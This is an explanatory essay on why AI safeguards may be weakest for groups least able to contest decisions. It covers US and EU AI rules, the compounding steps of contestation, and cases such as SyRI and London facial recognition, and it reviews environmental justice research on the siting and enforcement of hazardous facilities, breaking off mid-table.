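# Why AI safeguards tend to be weakest for people who cannot contest them

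## Safeguards, contestation and the comparison with pollution

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a visa, a welfare payment, a loan, a job interview or parole. An AI safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or repairs harm from such a system, such as a test before launch, an appeal or a fine. People differ greatly in what they can do about a bad decision. A bank customer can complain, hire a lawyer, call a newspaper or switch banks. A prisoner, a welfare claimant or an asylum seeker in detention usually has few of those options, and speakers of a language with a small market have little leverage over a company that earns almost nothing from them.

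For about four decades, pollution researchers have asked whether hazards, and weak protection from them, are concentrated among people with little power to object. The same question applies to AI. Do people who cannot contest a system get weaker safeguards than those who can, and if so, why?

### The layers of a safeguard

Protection from an AI system comes in layers, any of which can be missing while the others are in place. The rules for US federal agencies include most of these layers. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies. It replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

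The most basic requirement is that somebody has a legal duty to act. The 2025 memo binds agencies, but it leaves out national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from its risk rules. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's failure to follow it would need another law to sue under.

Classification comes next and determines which systems the duty covers. The memo's category is high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including parole decisions, asylum and detention risk assessments, and benefit eligibility. An official can still remove a listed use from the category by documenting that it does not meet the definition. The corresponding category in the European Union's AI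 Act is the high-risk AI system. Most of the layers above classification do not apply to a system outside the category.

For AI systems in this category, US agencies must follow seven "minimum practices". They must test a system and write an impact assessment before using it, then monitor it after launch for changes in the software, the data or the setting. The other four practices cover operator training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback.

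The two memos differ most on notice, the layer that tells a person that AI played a part in a decision. The 2024 memo required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to tell them about any right to appeal. It allowed exceptions, for example during an active police investigation. Agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The seven practices of 2025 include neither duty. They do keep the appeal, and OMB still tells agencies to give people a timely human review "when appropriate". An agency can therefore owe an appeal to somebody who does not know that AI was involved. Other laws often require agencies to give reasons for a denial, but a letter can give reasons without mentioning the software.

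EU law puts more emphasis on notice. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must tell people when those systems play a part in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a further right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. Much of this does not apply yet. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on the Act's listed high-risk uses.

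The last two layers are outside audits, done by someone who does not answer to the operator, and penalties. Both US memos place the reviewer inside the agency and require only that the reviewer was not involved in developing the system. The penalty for an agency that fails to meet the minimum practices is that it must stop using the AI. The EU AI Act has a chapter on penalties, and the law firm Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

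### Contestation as a chain

To contest a system is to challenge it, or one of its decisions, in a way that can change the outcome. People can do this by complaining, appealing, suing, voting, publicizing the problem or leaving. Some researchers use narrower definitions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits contestability to the ability to alter a past decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates it from "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one next time. The wider definition is more useful for comparing groups, because some groups lack certain options entirely. A visa applicant, for example, has no vote, and a prisoner cannot switch to another provider. Sometimes a proxy, such as a parent, an attorney general or a campaign group, contests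 on their behalf.

To challenge a decision successfully, a person must know that a system had a part in it, understand what the system got wrong, have legal standing (a recognised right to bring the challenge), and be able to afford the case. To help anybody else, they must also get the system itself changed, which winning does not guarantee. Individual Australians won tribunal cases against Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, but the scheme continued.

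Let p₁ be the share of people who clear the first step, p₂ the share of those who then clear the second, and so on. The share who reach the end is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If half of those remaining clear each of four steps, one sixteenth, or about 6%, reach the end.

| Share clearing each step | Left after four steps | Left after six steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 53% |
| 70% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% | 2% |

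The percentages are invented, but they show how differences at each step compound. A group with a 90% chance of clearing each step is less than twice as likely to clear any one step as a group with a 50% chance, but it is about ten times as likely to clear four steps and about 34 times as likely to clear six. Fixing a single step helps the second group only a little. Raising one of four steps from 50% to certainty increases its overall chance of success from 6% to 12.5%, and if any other step has a zero chance, the overall chance stays at zero. The cost explanation starts from the fact that an operator's expected bill for its mistakes also depends on the product of these probabilities.

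Each share in the formula has to be a share of the people who reached that step. Suppose half of a population clears all four steps and the other half clears none. Half the population gets through, but multiplying the 50% pass rates measured across everybody would give only 6%, because the same people fail every step. An overall appeal rate can likewise look respectable even when one group never appeals.

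*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) provides some evidence on where real challenges fail. It describes a similar pipeline with five kinds of failure: no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without a remedy. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence of how the system behaved. Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the use of a risk score in sentencing although the defendant could not check how the software had weighed his information.

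Stewart attributes that gap mostly to selection, so it should not be read as the effect of evidence. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and a strong case tends to win both the documents and the judgment. Eleven cases is also a small number, and one person did all the coding. The sample excludes anyone who never learned of the system and so never became a case. Still, government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, which suggests how much a strong proxy can matter. The only success without evidence came through politics, when California dropped mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

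### The claim, and ways to misread it

The claim to be tested is that the less able a group is to contest an AI system, the weaker that group's safeguards are relative to the harm the system can do.

Safeguards protect people only if someone runs the tests and hears the appeals, so rules that are strong on paper but weak in practice can make the claim look false. For example, the US list of presumed high-impact uses includes asylum, detention and travel approval, which makes immigrants seem well covered.

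Counting safeguards is also misleading, because the claim is about safeguards in proportion to risk. A detention risk score with a test, a human reviewer and an appeal has more safeguards than a library's book recommender, which may have none. The detention score could still be less well safeguarded relative to its risk, since an error may keep someone detained for months. A group can also have weak safeguards overall that are still enough for the modest risk it faces.

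Some systems have few safeguards because they do no harm, and these are not evidence either way about the role of power. But it is hard to establish that a system is harmless, because a low number of complaints could mean either that it does no harm or that the people it harms cannot complain.

### Low-rights environments

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, gave an early version of the idea in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. She argued that poor people become the test subjects for new technology because they offer "low rights environments" with "few expectations of political accountability and transparency" (quoted in Rebecca Tushnet's review for the online law journal Jotwell). She had already applied the phrase "low rights environments" to poor communities, dictatorships and military operations in The American Prospect in 2014. In that article, she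 also wrote that immigrants face more collection of biometric data, such as fingerprints, because they have less political power to resist it.

Eubanks's book follows three American programmes, and Indiana's fits the idea best. The state hired IBM to automate decisions on medical coverage and got rid of most caseworkers, and the new system wrongly denied thousands of people. After a backlash, Indiana brought some caseworkers back. People she quotes thought there were now almost enough caseworkers for claimants who complain, but too few for those who can't.

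Allegheny County in Pennsylvania counts against a simple version of the claim. The county uses a predictive model to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Eubanks told Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, that the county is completely transparent about the model and used participatory design. Families under investigation for neglect have very little power, yet they got openness that many better-off people never get from their bank or insurer. Eubanks still called the system one of the most dangerous she had seen, because its data come largely from public services and so over-represent the poor. By her count, as Jotwell relays it, a quarter of the model's variables measure poverty directly. She objects to the choice of target, which transparency and participatory design did not change.

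Eubanks suggests that designers test their work by asking whether they could do the same thing if they aimed it at anyone but poor and working people. Tushnet thinks this test is too hopeful. Many people who are not poor put up with airport screening and corporate targeting, so a "yes" does not prove much. She suggests asking instead whether wealthier people can buy their way out.

Showing that richer people get better protection requires a comparison between groups, which three programmes aimed at poor people cannot provide. Pollution researchers have long made such comparisons.

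### What carries over from pollution

Environmental justice is the research field and movement concerned with the unequal distribution of pollution and of protection from it. It covers who bears the risk, whose experience counts and who takes part in the decisions. Several of its subjects have counterparts in AI. Siting, or deciding where to put a hazardous plant, corresponds to deployment, or deciding whom to use a system on. Air monitors, which show what a plant emits, correspond to testing and error reporting. Inspections and fines correspond to AI enforcement, and in both fields regulators can end up enforcing a law for only some of the people it covers.

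The comparison with pollution is weak in places. Researchers can count the people who live near a refinery, but an AI system affects people by category, such as visa applicants or benefit claimants, wherever they live. A refinery's neighbours also breathe the same air for years and can compare their experiences, whereas an AI system often harms someone through a single wrong decision sent only to that person. This makes it harder for those affected to organise, though it may make the harm easier to prove, because a denial has a date and a file, while hardly anyone can trace a particular cancer to a particular refinery.

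The most important difference is probably who runs the hazard. In the standard pollution case, a public agency regulates a private firm. With AI in policing, welfare and immigration, the operator is often the state, so one part of government supervises another and a fine only moves public money around. Some polluters are also public, such as municipal sewage works and military bases, and they are the closer comparison.

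Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, had already connected the two fields. They propose that auditors of algorithms borrow from environmental justice by considering more kinds of evidence, giving people meaningful access to redress and judging a system's impact in the place where it operates. They are also concerned with AI's own carbon, water and mineral footprint. The paper is conceptual and pr​ovides questions for auditors to ask, but it does not test whether some groups get weaker enforcement than others. It cites a survey of 189 people in or close to algorithmic auditing, whose biggest complaints were that organisations would not agree to audits and that nobody could enforce the results.

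### Four explanations

If safeguards do turn out thinner for people who cannot contest them, there are four main candidates for the cause.

- Political voice: officials protect the groups that can make them pay for neglect, at the ballot box or in the press, and attend less to the rest.
- Cost: an operator buys safeguards only as long as they save it money, and mistakes about people who cannot contest them cost it little.
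- Missing information: when the people affected cannot recognise or report an error, neither the operator nor the regulator sees anything to fix.
- Discretion: rules leave officials free to decide whether, when and how strictly to apply them, and officials are laxer where they expect no challenge.

These explanations overlap in practice. A detained asylum seeker has no vote, usually no money for a lawyer and little idea what software the agency runs, and the officials in charge have wide discretion. Weak safeguards in that case would fit all four explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires cases where they predict different outcomes, such as a poor group with powerful allies, or a safeguard that officials withhold even though it costs almost nothing.

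## Where hazards and AI systems are placed

Environmental justice research began with the question of where hazardous sites are placed. In 1982 North Carolina started building a landfill in Warren County, a poor and mostly Black area, for soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Residents and civil rights groups fought the project through civil disobedience, which led to more than 500 arrests. Two members of Congress then asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out who lived near such landfills in the Southeast.

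GAO's *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) covers the four offsite hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states. Black people made up 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% of the population in the census areas around them, compared with between 22% and 30% in the three states where the landfills were located. At least a quarter of the people in each area were poor. Four landfills are too few to establish a national pattern, and GAO did not examine why officials and companies had picked these sites or who lived there when the landfills opened.

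The GAO report describes how North Carolina chose Warren County for the landfill. Officials screened more than 90 locations on criteria including soil, groundwater, road access and distance from towns. Two sites remained, one in Warren County and one in Chatham County, and the state considered them essentially equivalent. The Chatham site was public land that the county refused to sell and the state had no power to take, while the Warren site was available. When the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked a federal court to stop the landfill as racial discrimination, the court refused and noted that nobody had suggested race as a motive in any earlier hearing. GAO gives no reason for Chatham's refusal, so politics may have had nothing to do with it. Still, after a long series of technical tests unrelated to race, the final choice depended on which county was able to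 refuse.

The United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) was the first national study of who lives near commercial hazardous waste facilities, which take in other companies' waste for a fee. It compared zip codes with and without these facilities. On average, minorities made up 12% of the population in zip codes with no facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or home values did, even when the study controlled for region and urbanisation.

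The church's findings on abandoned toxic waste sites are weaker than they seem. Three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with such a site, but so did more than half of all Americans.

### How the choice of area changes the answer

A University of Massachusetts group led by Douglas Anderton reran the comparison with census tracts, which average about 4,000 people and are generally smaller than zip codes. The group's *Hazardous-Waste Facilities* (1994) reports no consistent, statistically significant difference in racial or ethnic make-up between tracts with a commercial facility and tracts without one. The group did find significant racial differences when it used larger areas, according to the summary in *Toxic Releases and Demography in Minneapolis/St.Paul*.

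An invented city of 20,000 residents, a quarter of them from minorities, shows how this can happen. A waste facility stands near the edge of an industrial tract with 1,000 residents, 200 of them from minorities. Two neighboring tracts, both within a mile of the facility, together have 4,000 residents, 2,400 of them from minorities. The other 15,000 residents, 2,400 of them from minorities, live further away. The facility's zip code covers all three tracts plus 5,000 people from the rest of the city, 800 of them from minorities.

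| Area counted as "near" | Minority share inside | Minority share outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host tract | 20% | 25% |
| One-mile ring | 52% | 16% |
| Zip code | 34% | 16% |

With host tracts, the people near the facility look slightly whiter than everybody else, because the two mostly minority tracts next door count as "elsewhere". The ring counts those tracts as near the facility. Using a large area can also make a disparity appear where there is none. Suppose the residents of the two minority tracts trade places with 4,000 people at the far end of the zip code, five miles from the facility. The zip code figures stay the same, but the minority share is now about 17% within a mile of the facility and 28% further away.

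In GAO's 1983 figures, the landfill area with the lowest Black share, 38%, was in Sumter County, South Carolina. The three neighbouring areas with borders within about four miles were 69%, 74% and 92% Black. Pooling all four areas raises the Black share to about 65%.

Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, measured how much national results depend on how the area near a facility is defined. They mapped the exact positions of 608 facilities that Vicki Been had matched to census tracts. In the tracts containing the facilities, 25.4% of residents were nonwhite, compared with 24.2% elsewhere. Within a mile of the facilities, 46.2% were nonwhite, compared with 24.0% elsewhere. With the one-mile measure, the gap in poverty rates grew from half a percentage point to 7.6 points.

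The causes were much the same as in the invented city. Nearly half of the facilities stood within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary. Host tracts also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so some of their residents lived far from the hazard. When Mohai and Saha built their one-mile neighbourhoods from zip codes, or from block groups, which are smaller than tracts, the racial gap stayed between 20 and 26 points. This is good evidence that the one-mile measure reflects a real difference in who lives near the facilities.

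The method also changed which causes looked important. When Mohai and Saha compared tracts that contained a facility with tracts that did not, a neighbourhood's mix of occupations predicted whether it had one. Its Black and Hispanic population shares did not, after controlling for economic and social factors. When they used distance to a facility instead, the racial shares remained strong predictors after the same controls. Mohai and Saha suggest that racial targeting or housing discrimination may explain this, but a regression on a single year's census is not enough to distinguish between the two.

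Distance from a site only approximates exposure, because wind and groundwater spread pollution unevenly. Pollution measurements, in turn, depend on where regulators put their air monitors. Findings also depend on the comparison group. The township around the Warren County landfill was 66% Black, three times the share in North Carolina but only slightly above the 60% in the county. A study that compares a site's neighbours with the rest of their county will not detect a tendency to place sites in certain counties.

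The best-known contrary result comes from GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), which studied a national sample of ordinary municipal landfills. At fewer than half of them, minorities made up a higher share of the people living within a mile than of those in the rest of the county, and the same was true of low-income people. Because GAO compared each area only with its own county, it could have missed differences between counties. But it counted people by their distance from the landfill, not by whether they lived in the same census tract, so the problem with host-tract comparisons cannot explain the result. Most likely, the pattern around hazardous waste facilities does not extend to every kind of dump.

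### Which came first

Even an accurate map of who lives near hazardous facilities today does not show how they came to live there. Companies may have put the facilities in areas that were already poor and minority. Or the facilities may have come first, and then those who could afford to leave did, and people with less money moved in because the housing was cheap. Only the first history fits the idea that companies look for neighbours who cannot fight back, while the second would point to the housing market as the cause.

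Been and Francis Gupta tested both in 1997 with national tract data and found little support for either. According to Mohai and Saha's 2015 review, *Which came first, people or pollution?*, the Black share of a tract's population at the start of a decade had no significant effect on whether the tract got a facility during that decade. The Hispanic share did seem to matter in 1970 but not in 1980 or 1990, and poorer tracts were less likely to get a facility. Neighbourhoods did not change much after a facility arrived. But Been and Gupta counted by host tract, and by that method there was hardly any disparity to explain.

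In Los Angeles, Manuel Pastor, Jim Sadd and John Hipp (2001) measured distances instead. *New Study Documents How Hazards Are Sited*, a UC Santa Cruz press release about Pastor's work, says the neighbourhoods that received facilities were already poorer, more blue-collar and more heavily minority than the others, with fewer homeowners and graduates. Pastor found no sign that minorities moved towards facilities afterwards. He estimated that banning new facilities wherever they would widen existing gaps by race or income would have blocked or changed nearly half of those that came to Los Angeles County between 1970 and 1990.

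The three researchers also found that facilities tended to go to areas where one minority group was replacing another, which they called "ethnic churning", even if the total minority share stayed the same. Prejudice against any one group does not easily explain this pattern. It makes more sense if neighbours who have just met are bad at organising.

Mohai and Saha (2015) ran a national test using distances in a companion study, also called *Which came first, people or pollution?*. They sorted 319 hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 into six groups by opening date, then compared people living within 3 km with everyone else, using the census closest to the opening. In every period, facilities opened in areas that were already disproportionately nonwhite. White residents were moving out of these areas and Hispanic and Asian residents were moving in, often a decade or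 two before the facility opened. Black residents showed little net movement. When Mohai and Saha reran the analysis by host tract instead of by distance, both the siting disparity and the later changes virtually vanished, which probably explains the earlier null results.

A weakness of their study is that it sometimes used census data collected after a facility opened. For facilities that opened from 1976 to 1980, for example, it used 1980 data. The trends before opening largely address this concern for the later groups, but not for the earliest one, because the data begin in 1970.

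The claim that race mattered independently of class is also less solid than the paper's conclusion suggests. With controls for property values, education and occupation, race consistently predicted where facilities opened between 1976 and 1990. For 1971 to 1975, neither the Black nor the Hispanic share of the population predicted siting in the expected direction. For 1991 to 1995, with only 24 facilities, only the Asian and Pacific Islander share did. Property values mattered only from 1981 onwards, so cheap land cannot fully explain the siting either.

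Saha and Mohai's earlier study of Michigan, described in their review, found little sign of racial or economic disparities in siting before 1970. Disparities appeared in the 1970s, grew in the 1980s and persisted in the 1990s. Nationally, they were largest around 1980. During those years, disasters such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump, made Americans fear hazardous waste. Mohai and Saha argue that white and affluent communities began to block new facilities, and that companies then took the "path of least resistance" to places with less political clout. If so, the disparity grew because some people became better at objecting, without any change in companies' attitudes towards the rest. The dates fit this account but do not prove it. The economist James Hamilton tested it more directly, using companies' expansion plans.

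For hazardous waste facilities, then, the balance of evidence now favours siting over later move-in, most clearly for those that opened between the mid-1970s and 1990. Migration may matter more for air pollution in general. The same review cites work by Pais and colleagues (2014), who followed individual American households from 1991 to 2007. White families who moved often tended to end up in cleaner and cleaner tracts, and Black families who moved often in dirtier ones, even after controls for economic status. The overall racial gap in exposure to air pollution has narrowed in recent decades but persists, as Balietti and Zeising (2025) note in *Who's Moving Forward and Who's Being Left Behind?*

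### Where AI systems are used

For AI, the question is where systems are deployed, not where data centres pollute, which is much closer to ordinary siting research. Some AI systems have a physical location, as a landfill does, so researchers can ask the same questions about who lives nearby.

In *Surveilling Surveillance*, Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021) studied where surveillance cameras are placed. They trained a model to spot cameras in street-view photographs, ran it on 1.6 million images from 16 large cities, and had people check what it found. The estimated density ranged from 0.2 visible cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.9 in Seoul. In the ten American cities, cameras were concentrated in commercial, industrial and mixed-use zones, and in neighbourhoods with larger nonwhite populations. The racial pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for land use.

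This is now a historical baseline, and it measures cameras rather than AI. A photograph cannot show whether software analyses the footage or whether the police ever see it. Many of the cameras belonged to private owners, who may have put them up for their own protection.

Live facial recognition in London is a more direct case. The Metropolitan Police park a van in a busy place, scan the faces of people walking past and compare them with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, the force did this 203 times, scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. Critics, including London Assembly member Zoë Garbett, point out that more than half of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average. In October 2025, the force also began a trial of fixed cameras in the centre of Croydon, a south London borough where about 23%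 of residents were Black at the 2021 census, compared with 13.5% in London as a whole.

Most of the problems with the pollution studies also apply here. "More than half" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of London's areas are above the average, which depends on whether an area is a borough or a few streets. Residents are also a poor guide to who gets scanned, because a van outside a railway station scans shoppers and commuters, many of whom live elsewhere. Even counting the residents within a one-mile ring would count the wrong people.

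The police say they go where the crime is, an explanation that waste companies lack. If that is true, a map of deployments could look racially skewed even though the force applied the same rule everywhere. But recorded crime depends partly on where officers already patrol and on who reports offences. Counts of deployments alone cannot settle whether the rule is applied equally. A better test would compare areas with similar levels of crime, preferably using reports from victims, and check whether the vans still go more often to those with more Black residents.

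AI systems also differ from pollution in that a deployment can be a service to the people living around it, a burden on them, or both. A hazardous waste landfill offers its neighbors little except perhaps jobs, but people in a high-crime area may want the police to use facial recognition there, because they are the most likely victims of the people on the watchlist. They are also the most likely to be falsely matched. How much of a burden the system is depends on things the map doesn't show, such as how accurate it is, who is put on the watchlist and what happens after a mistake.

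Unequal placement is often unavoidable for systems without a physical location, because a welfare system can only process claimants and a visa system can only process applicants. Most people assessed by a benefits algorithm are poor, but this is not evidence of how well the agency protects them. Comparing who is assessed becomes informative when an agency could have chosen differently within the group, as a tax office can when it picks which returns to audit.

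The Dutch government chose where to use SyRI, short for System Risk Indication. Under legislation from 2014, the system could combine records on work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and much else to flag people for investigation as possible fraudsters. Authorities ran it on whole neighbourhoods, and the state confirmed in court that they had used it only in so-called problem districts. It would not have screened someone with identical records in a wealthier district. Because SyRI never ran elsewhere, it produced no evidence that fraud was more common in the chosen districts, which the authorities might have given as their reason for choosing them.

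SyRI's safeguards were also weak. The law did not require the authorities to tell people that the system had flagged them, and the government kept the risk model secret, so residents had little chance of knowing there was anything to contest. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers contested the system on residents' behalf.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges were concerned that such a system could link poverty or an immigrant background to fraud, but they said that using it only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. They decided the case on the ground that neither the residents nor the court could check how SyRI selected suspects.

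## Who gets inspections and penalties in environmental law

How much pollution a plant's neighbours breathe depends partly on how officials enforce the law. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for air and water pollution, while state agencies do most of the inspecting and enforcing and have a lot of freedom in how they do it. If officials inspect one plant every year and never inspect another, the same limits can protect the first plant's neighbours much better than the second's.

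Enforcement begins when officials choose which plants to inspect. Inspectors may miss a violation, or the agency may fail to record one they find. Officials then decide whether to act, with anything from a warning letter to a lawsuit. A settlement or a court sets any penalty. Finally, someone has to check that the violation has stopped.

People can lose protection at any of these stages. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, counted 697 facilities that EPA still listed in January 2026 for "high priority" air violations dating back more than 34 months. Only 12% of facilities with air violations had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. Officials already knew about these violations, so more inspections alone would not have helped people living nearby.

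### Penalties and prosecutions

In September 1992 the National Law Journal, a legal weekly, accused EPA of punishing polluters less in minority areas. Its reporters, Marianne Lavelle and Marcia Coyle, looked up the zip code of each polluter in civil court cases that ended between 1985 and March 1991. They compared the quarter of zip codes with the highest white share of the population to the quarter with the lowest. The average penalty was $153,607 in the white areas, 46% higher than the $105,028 average in the minority areas. Dozens of articles and books cited the investigation, and EPA set up an internal committee to look into the question.

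Atlas (2001), in *Rush to Judgment*, reanalysed the cases and found that when a case covered violations at several sites, EPA staff typically entered a separate database record for each site and put the whole penalty on every record. A single $100,000 penalty for violations at 30 sites would appear as 30 penalties of $100,000. About a quarter of the records came from such cases, and the reporters had apparently counted each record as a separate case.

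Atlas removed the duplicates and checked the key facts of 93% of his 915 cases against settlements, court opinions and official notices. He also dropped cases in which the government was only recovering clean-up costs. He used the population within a mile of each violation instead of zip codes, which typically cover about 40 square miles, and controlled for case features such as the type of violation, the year and whether the defendant was a public body.

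When Atlas repeated the reporters' comparison on his corrected data, the average penalty was higher in minority areas ($133,808) than in white ones ($113,791), the reverse of what the reporters had found. The average was also about twice as high in low-income areas as in high-income ones, but 15 of the 586 cases in the comparison accounted for 40% of the money, and without them the income gap fell from about $80,000 to less than $9,000.

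Penalties still rose with an area's minority share after Atlas applied the controls. A violation that drew a $40,000 penalty in an all-white area would draw about $59,000 in an area where half the residents belonged to minorities. Atlas did not take this as proof of discrimination against white people. His model explained less than a fifth of the variation in penalties, and he thought the pattern might disappear if he had data on factors such as the severity of each offence.

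The 1992 figures are therefore unreliable, and Atlas's figures are good evidence that EPA's court penalties were not lower in minority areas during those years. They are weaker evidence that EPA punished polluters equally, because a penalty is also supposed to take back what the polluter saved by breaking the law. If a firm pays $100,000 after saving $80,000, its real punishment is $20,000, less than that of a firm that pays $50,000 after saving nothing.

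Atlas's cases are also of little help in studying the earlier stages of enforcement, because they include only polluters that the government took to court and that paid a penalty. Suppose two areas each have 20 serious violations, which carry penalties of $200,000, and 80 minor ones, which carry penalties of $20,000. Officials penalise all of them in the first area, but only 15 of the serious violations and five of the minor ones in the second. The average penalty would be $56,000 in the first area and $155,000 in the second, even though 80 violations in the second area went unpenalised.

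| | Violations penalised | Average penalty | Total penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First area | 100 | $56,000 | $5.6 million |
| Second area | 20 | $155,000 | $3.1 million |

The average penalty is much higher in the neglected area. There is no evidence that this happened in Atlas's cases, but comparing penalties cannot rule it out.

The law review article *Liberty and Environmental Justice for All?* (2018) compares types of enforcement action rather than penalty sizes, grading about 26,000 actions from 2010 to 2015 as informal, formal or legal. Actions were milder in congressional districts with larger minority populations. This is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the analysis does not control for how serious each violation was and a congressional district contains hundreds of thousands of people. The article's claim that income made no difference is also doubtful, because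 it describes the effect of income as neither positive nor negative, yet highly statistically significant. The effect of each dollar of income probably rounds to zero, which could happen even if rich and poor districts differed a lot.

Criminal prosecution, which can end in prison, is the harshest sanction and is rare. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Sustainability*, Pierce Greenberg of Clemson University and three colleagues mapped 732 federal prosecutions for environmental crimes between 2011 and 2020. According to the Washington State University press release *EPA criminal sanctions align with area's wealth, not pollution*, prosecutions were more common in richer and better-educated counties. A county at the 84th percentile of socioeconomic status had 24% more prosecutions than a county in the middle. Prosecutions were not correlated with air or water quality, and counties with cleaner land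 had more of them. The pattern held under both Obama and Trump.

Greenberg and his colleagues do not know how many environmental crimes took place in each county, so they cannot say what share the government prosecuted. Large industrial polluters can often settle or avoid prosecution, which may push prosecutors towards individuals and small companies in less polluted places. Counties further from an EPA criminal enforcement office also had fewer prosecutions. Wealthy residents may press officials harder, but a map of prosecutions can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of where EPA has its offices.

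### Inspections

Konisky (2009), in *Environmental Justice and Government Performance*, studied how states enforced the federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. For each county and year, he added up inspections, notices of violation and punitive actions. States took fewer of these actions in poorer counties. For every extra percentage point of poverty, they took about 2.3% fewer on air, 1.4% fewer on water and 5.4% fewer on hazardous waste, according to a summary by Konisky and Schario (2008), *Environmental Justice and Government Behavior*. A county one standard deviation poorer than another got about a third less hazardous waste enforcement. After controlling for income, Konisky found little sign of a racial gap.

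These effects are large, but county totals are a crude measure. They combine inspections with penalties, so they do not show whether poor counties get fewer of one or both. The controls listed in the summary include the number of regulated sites in a county but not how many broke the law, and a county with cleaner plants may need less enforcement. Race and poverty are closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Counties, like the zip codes in the siting studies, can also combine very different neighbourhoods. *Examining Environmental Justice in Facility-Level Regulatory Enforcement* (Konisky and Schario, 2010) looked at the population around individual water polluters from 2000 to 2005 and found modest disparities by race as well as by class.

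But studies of individual plants do not always find a gap. In *Spatial Patterns in Regulatory Enforcement*, Shadbegian and Gray (2009) counted air pollution inspections and enforcement actions at 1,616 factories around Los Angeles, Boston, Columbus and Houston between 2000 and 2002. They had confidential census data on each factory's size, age and fuel use, so they could compare similar factories much better than Konisky could. Factories in minority areas got slightly fewer inspections and enforcement actions, and factories in poor areas tended to get slightly more, but these differences were generally not statistically significant. Larger factories and those that burned more fuel got more attention.

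Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton's later review, *Environmental Justice* (2010), reached much the same conclusion. The effects for minority areas were nearly always small and insignificant, and poorer areas seemed to get more regulatory activity, which surprised the researchers. They also found very little evidence that the make-up of a neighbourhood affected how much its factories emitted. Their data came from the same four cities, so the review adds little independent evidence to the earlier paper.

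Shadbegian and Gray found that factories got more attention in counties with higher voter turnout and more Democratic voters. Turnout was much lower where more residents were poor or belonged to minorities, with correlations of about −0.7. When the researchers dropped their other controls and tested poverty and minority share one at a time, each was associated with significantly fewer inspections. Which result is more relevant depends on the question. If officials neglect minority areas because few people there vote, a model that controls for turnout will show little effect of race, even though those areas still get fewer inspections.

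Inspection counts also don't show how quickly officials return to a plant that has broken the rules. Between 2001 and 2017, state agencies carried out more than 120,000 inspections at about 6,700 large water polluters, including factories and municipal sewage works. In neighbourhoods with almost no poverty, they returned to known violators nearly 70 days sooner than to compliant plants. This gap shrank as poverty rose and disappeared once about a fifth of residents were poor. Above that level, violators waited longer than compliant plants. The gap also shrank as the Hispanic share of the population rose, from about 22 days to zero at a share of roughly 27%. The Black share of the population had no clear effect on the gap.

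Yet on average, plants in poorer neighbourhoods got their next inspection about two weeks sooner than plants elsewhere. Counting visits alone would suggest that these neighbourhoods were better protected, but officials were not directing the visits at the plants that most needed them. This may help explain why poor areas look well served in some studies. Officials may have been trying to spare struggling towns the cost of fines, though that would be a better reason for lowering a fine than for delaying an inspection.

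### Violations that officials do not record

All these comparisons rely to some extent on agencies' own records, which leave out violators the agencies failed to catch or chose not to record. In *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, Konisky and Reenock (2013) tried to estimate how many were missing, using data on the same "high priority" category of air violations at about 40,000 facilities a year from 2001 to 2004.

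The official violation rate is the share of plants that break the law multiplied by the share of those violators that officials record. Two neighbourhoods can therefore have the same official rate for very different reasons, as these invented figures show.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that break the law | 10% | 16% |
| Violators that officials record | 80% | 50% |
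| Official violation rate | 8% | 8% |
| Plants that break the law unrecorded | 2% | 8% |

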